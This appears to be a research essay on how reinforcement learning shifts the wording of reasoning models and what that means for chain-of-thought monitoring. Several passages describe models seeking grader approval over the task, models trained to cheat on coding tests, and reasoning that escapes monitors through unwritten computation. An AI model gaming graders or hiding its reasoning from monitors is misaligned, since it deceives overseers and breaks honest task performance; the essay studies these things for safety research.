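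To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority for all three on short programming tasks. On the other tests, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5.

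This is fairly strong evidence that training changed what guided o3's behaviour, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The study doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Because the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, the results also don't show how strongly the released model follows its grader.

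The change looks like a direct effect of the reward rather than random drift, because paying attention to what a grader rewards is useful on almost any training task. Its steady growth in one direction fits this explanation. The new meanings of "watchers" and "scoreboard" may be a symptom of the same change, since a model that reasons more about graders needs words for them. "Vantage" and "marinade" have no such connection to graders. The repetition of "disclaim" mostly appeared after capabilities training, when the late checkpoint was already following the grader.

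Wording and motives can also change separately. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned one. R1-Zero's language drifted, but its reasoning looked mostly benign. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases but wrote about it in only 30–32%.

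Nostalgebraist accepts that models can adapt to what they predict a grader wants, but distinguishes this from fixed habits left by training, which a model repeats even when the evidence shows that they no longer help. The distinction fits o3 well, since its odd vocabulary appears on both chemistry questions and alignment tests, while its promise-keeping depends heavily on what it predicts will be rewarded.

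Following the grader isn't necessarily a departure from the pretrained prior, either. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked the late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. A base model can learn this behaviour from the many examples in human writing of students who write what they think the examiner wants. Reinforcement learning could have produced o3's reward-seeking by making that behaviour more common, which would be sharpening. Nobody has measured how common it was in o3's base model.

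## What should be expected of longer and larger training runs?

Frontier runs use vastly more computing power than the early models did, but computing power is a poor measure of how strongly a run optimizes any one habit. The number of updates, the number of rollouts and the KL divergence from the starting model are better measures, though companies rarely publish them. So even if the early models drifted because their developers optimized them unusually hard, as one objection holds, greater computing power alone doesn't show that frontier models will drift more.

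The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pieced together some of the public information about training compute in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). OpenAI released its chart of o1's training without absolute compute figures. According to Ord, most observers believe that o3's reinforcement learning still used much less compute than its pretraining. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the two amounts had become about equal.

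| Run | Updates | Rollouts | Reinforcement learning compared with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook negotiators | Thousands | Thousands | Wrote about as much text as they had learned from |
| R1-Zero | 10,400 | 5.3 million | Wrote about 0.2% as many tokens as its base model had read |
| o3 | Not public | Not public | Probably far less compute than pretraining |
| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | About as much compute as pretraining |

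The comparisons for the Facebook agents and R1-Zero are rough. A human negotiation averaged about 50 words, so after about 5,800 practice conversations of that length, the agents had generated as much text as their training set contained. The figure for R1-Zero assumes that its responses averaged 6,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on 14.8 trillion. Relative to the amount of text each model had already been trained on, the 2017 Facebook run was far larger. Frontier runs don't always have more updates, either. When Lu and colleagues mixed human text into the translation game, the English lasted for about 150,000 updates before it collapsed, which is 14 times the length of R1-Zero's run.

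In older work, the GPT-2 model that learned to write positive texts ended with a KL divergence of about 2 nats per token from its starting point, and the worst of the Reddit summarizers ended at about 5. No developer appears to have published a comparable figure for a frontier reasoning model. A total would be misleading anyway, because a 30,000-token chain of thought that moved by just 0.01 nats per token would have a total divergence of 300 nats, more than the summarizer's, and might still read as ordinary English.

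So the early models probably did move unusually far per token, as the objection says. But this doesn't explain why R1-Zero began mixing languages after very little reinforcement learning compared with its pretraining.

### Where the extra compute goes

The compute used in a reinforcement learning run is roughly the number of updates, times the rollouts per update, times the tokens per rollout, times the compute per token, which grows with model size. Suppose one developer trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000-token rollouts, and another trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 30,000-token rollouts. If both make 10,000 updates with 512 rollouts per update, the larger run uses about 3,000 times as much compute for the same number of updates and rewards.

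Rollouts also tend to lengthen during training. R1-Zero's grew from a few hundred tokens to about 9,000 over its first 8,000 updates. When length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the updates.

How far training shifts wording that the reward ignores depends a lot on whether extra rollouts go into more updates or into larger batches for each update. The random part of each update comes from sampling a limited number of rollouts, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. In the previous section's example, random shifts of 0.05 typically moved the log-odds of a word by 5 over 10,000 updates. Making 100 times as many updates would raise that to 50, while putting 100 times as many rollouts into each update would lower it to 0.5 for the same increase in compute.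 Developers often take larger steps when they use more rollouts per update, which would offset some of the difference.

Mixing tasks spreads the training pressure unevenly. If 1% of rollouts are chemistry problems, a trick that works only in chemistry gets about 1% of the reinforcement. The choice between words such as "check" and "verify" comes up in nearly every rollout, so training can affect it throughout the run.

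A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout, while a model in pretraining learns something from every token. Ord's companion essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that switching from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. That limits how fast a model can learn from reward, but it does little to protect the pretrained prior. Singling out a one-in-a-million behaviour takes about 20 bits, and R1-Zero's rollouts could have supplied up to 5.3 million. Random drift can also occur without any information from the reward.

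### How much further can reinforcement learning scale?

Ord's main estimate compares using compute for reinforcement learning with using it for longer reasoning when the model answers. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the AIME from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much answering compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the slower rate for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's later chart, which covers o1 and o3, is roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

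Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute would match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that a similar gain takes 1,000 times more compute used to answer questions. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as that, so he arrives at 1,000,000 times more. Early increases were cheap because they started from almost nothing. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

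If he is right, the growth of 2024 and 2025 can't be extrapolated in a straight line to predict drift. But he also found that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from letting models use longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the drift in large models has appeared in long private reasoning. His curves also track test scores, which can level off while the wording keeps changing. Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect that this happened in the original translation experiments.

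Replies to Ord mostly dispute the size of the effect. The million-fold figure is the least reliable part, since it applies one rough conversion on top of another. Low information per rollout can't explain the shallow slope by itself, because a method that is always 10,000 times less efficient gives the same line on a logarithmic chart, shifted to the right. Longer rollouts could flatten the line, for the square-root reason above. If so, developers might steepen it again by controlling length or supplying better tasks. Another reply is that reinforcement learning raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, which wouldn't show up in a comparison at moderate scores. If models can learn some skills only by practising them, companies will keep paying for reinforcement learning even at a poor rate of return.

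### Better base models

Pretraining no longer seems to have stalled, as it did when Ord wrote. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argues that other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. It includes measurements of how well OpenAI's base models predict a held-out sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the average surprise per token fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year afterward.

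The curve can be interpreted in other ways. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale its pretraining for two years, and applied the accumulated research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord worries the shape is an artifact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

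The same data suggest how much of the improvement came from later training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, capability scores rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point annual gain of the best open-weight models.

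A better base model should reduce drift if everything else stays the same, because it already solves more of the training problems and so needs to change less. But developers give better models harder problems, which brings the success rate back down. Improving a model's ability to predict code also doesn't necessarily make its private reasoning more readable. If the pretraining data include chains of thought like o3's, a better base model will also be better at predicting those.

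Policy could also shift the balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss and not cross them until their monitoring improves. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Companies would then be applying more optimization to a prior that had stopped improving.

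### Pressures and anchors in current training

Developers have loosened the KL penalty. At the theoretical optimum, R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001 would let one extra unit of reward offset 1,000 nats of improbability under the reference model, so the penalty hardly restrains anything the reward favours. Even a small penalty could still keep wording that doesn't affect the reward close to the reference model's, but only if that model stays fixed. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model repeatedly, as NVIDIA did in ProRL, and DAPO omits the penalty altogether. Closed companies haven't disclosed what they do.

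Length penalties also push models toward shorter forms, as the experiment with "that" showed. Harder tasks add to this pressure because they start from lower success rates and usually need longer reasoning.

Filters and consistency rewards limit drift, but only in what they measure. OpenAI deliberately avoids this kind of anchor. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) restates the company's commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to its frontier models' reasoning. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that when nobody supervises the reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a misaligned idea there. Training also gives it no direct incentive to keep that reasoning in good English. Pachocki adds that the boundary between supervised and unsupervised reasoning is blurring, because models now reason while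 they talk to people, use tools and work with other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. That supervision may well keep the wording readable as a side effect.

Training on a mix of tasks helps most against changes in meaning that increase reward in only one setting, as Jacob and colleagues found when they varied the rules of their strategy game. It helps much less against stray words that appear in every setting without lowering reward.

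Repeated mid-training could reduce drift or let it build up. 1a3orn suspects that companies alternate mid-training with reinforcement learning, which would make the process a large-scale relative of seeded iterated learning. That should reduce drift if the developer chooses readable reasoning for the model to imitate. But if the data are raw reasoning from an older model that has drifted, each generation starts with the drift of the previous one.

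### Predictions that could fail

The safest prediction is that wording will drift in long runs that reward only outcomes and have nothing tying the text to a fixed standard. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and Clark and colleagues' runs without penalties fit this prediction. OpenAI's observations of "scoreboard" fit too, although outsiders don't know what else was in o3's reward. A run of this kind would refute the prediction if words kept their meanings throughout and their frequencies held steady, apart from those of words such as "wait" that accompany better reasoning. Researchers would have to decide in advance how much change counts as drift. The prediction covers drift on the scale of mixed languages and favourite words, and doesn't extend to unreadable text, which nobody has shown to be the usual outcome.

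If most of this drift is accidental, runs that differ only in their random seed should drift in different directions. Some shared habits would be weak evidence against this prediction, because DeepSeek-V3-Base already writes Chinese well and any copy of it might start mixing in Chinese. But the prediction would be wrong if every run took up "marinade". So far the support comes from Clark and colleagues' runs, which settled on opposite grammatical habits. Sullivan and Koller's tests, in which small models had trouble reading one another, support it less clearly. The vocabulary that o3 shares with GPT-5 isn't evidence against the prediction, because GPT-5 may have inherited the words.

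Novel tasks should produce more drift than familiar ones, provided the model succeeds often enough to learn anything. This prediction has the least support of all, since it rests on Sullivan and Koller's three small models and the theoretical point that rare successes lie further from the starting policy. A fair test would use a single base model and match the number of updates and the length of rollouts across tasks, because hard problems tend to produce longer answers, which give odd words more chances to appear. If legibility fell as much on the easy tasks as on the hard ones, novelty would not be the cause.

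Anchors have reduced drift in nearly every experiment that tried them, although the effect can wear off, as it did when Lu and colleagues mixed in human text. It is much less certain that anchors lower performance. In theory, a constraint can never raise the highest reward a policy could reach, and DeepSeek's consistency reward did lower coding scores slightly. But training seldom reaches the highest possible reward. In the translation game, the agents with the best anchors produced better German than the agents that drifted, and resetting the weights restored the English with little loss in performance. To test whether anchors lower performance, anchored and unanchored copies of a large model could be trained with equal compute and compared on problems hard enough to reveal a difference. If they did equally well, that prediction would be wrong. The prediction that anchors reduce drift would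 be wrong if meanings changed just as much under an anchor that preserved grammar, which could easily happen with a reward that only checks which language a word belongs to.

### What the predictions leave open

None of this shows when frontier models' reasoning will become unreadable, or how quickly that would happen. To estimate the rate, an outsider would need to know the number of updates, the rollouts and step size in each, and any anchors the company uses. They would also need a measured curve relating these to drift in a model of similar size. The public record doesn't show drift moving steadily in one direction either. Non-Latin tokens became slightly rarer in OpenAI's models before they became much more common, and Claude Opus 5.5 writes more readably than Opus 5 on most of Clark and colleagues' measures.

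A change of goals doesn't follow either, though there are more direct reasons to worry about one. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that alignment drawn from pretraining, including the kind that persona selection describes, can break down under further optimization. With enough training on very hard objectives, a model that thinks aligned-seeming thoughts can learn to bend them to suit the objective. He believes that recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model were probably an example. If so, long training can overcome a prior over goals, and the evidence is what the model did and how it justified it. Such a model might still write clear English, since the thoughts it bends sound aligned.

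Training can also change how a model reasons without making its text stranger. OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to measure what it calls controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase. It considers a low score good for monitoring. All 13 models it tested did badly, and no frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. In OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during training. The reward for correct answers did not depend on this ability. But the fall isn't language drift, because a model can ignore a request for lowercase letters and still reason in plain English.

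It may not be typical of reinforcement learning, either. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. One possible reason for the difference is that the OLMo run used only mathematics tasks, whereas a broader mixture can include tasks that reward following instructions.

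### Computation that is never written down

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the public alarm about Astra concerned reasoning that doesn't appear in the text.

A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers, and the number of layers limits how much it can work out before it has to write something. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report that Astra uses recurrent depth, which runs the same layers more than once per token and so lets the model work out more before it writes. Pachocki didn't deny this, but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would mean Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

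Language drift is a change in the words a model uses, so it doesn't reveal reasoning that the model never writes down. A model could do most of its reasoning internally and still write flawless English, with a small KL divergence from its base model. This could happen without any reward overcoming a prior. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models which predict text better go on to do better without a written chain of thought, so progress in pretraining alone can reduce how much of the reasoning a reader sees. A KL penalty or a consistency reward wouldn't prevent this, because both act only on tokens that the model writes.

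The two problems may still interact. As a model relies less on its written reasoning, the wording has less effect on whether the answer is right, so training does even less to keep it stable.
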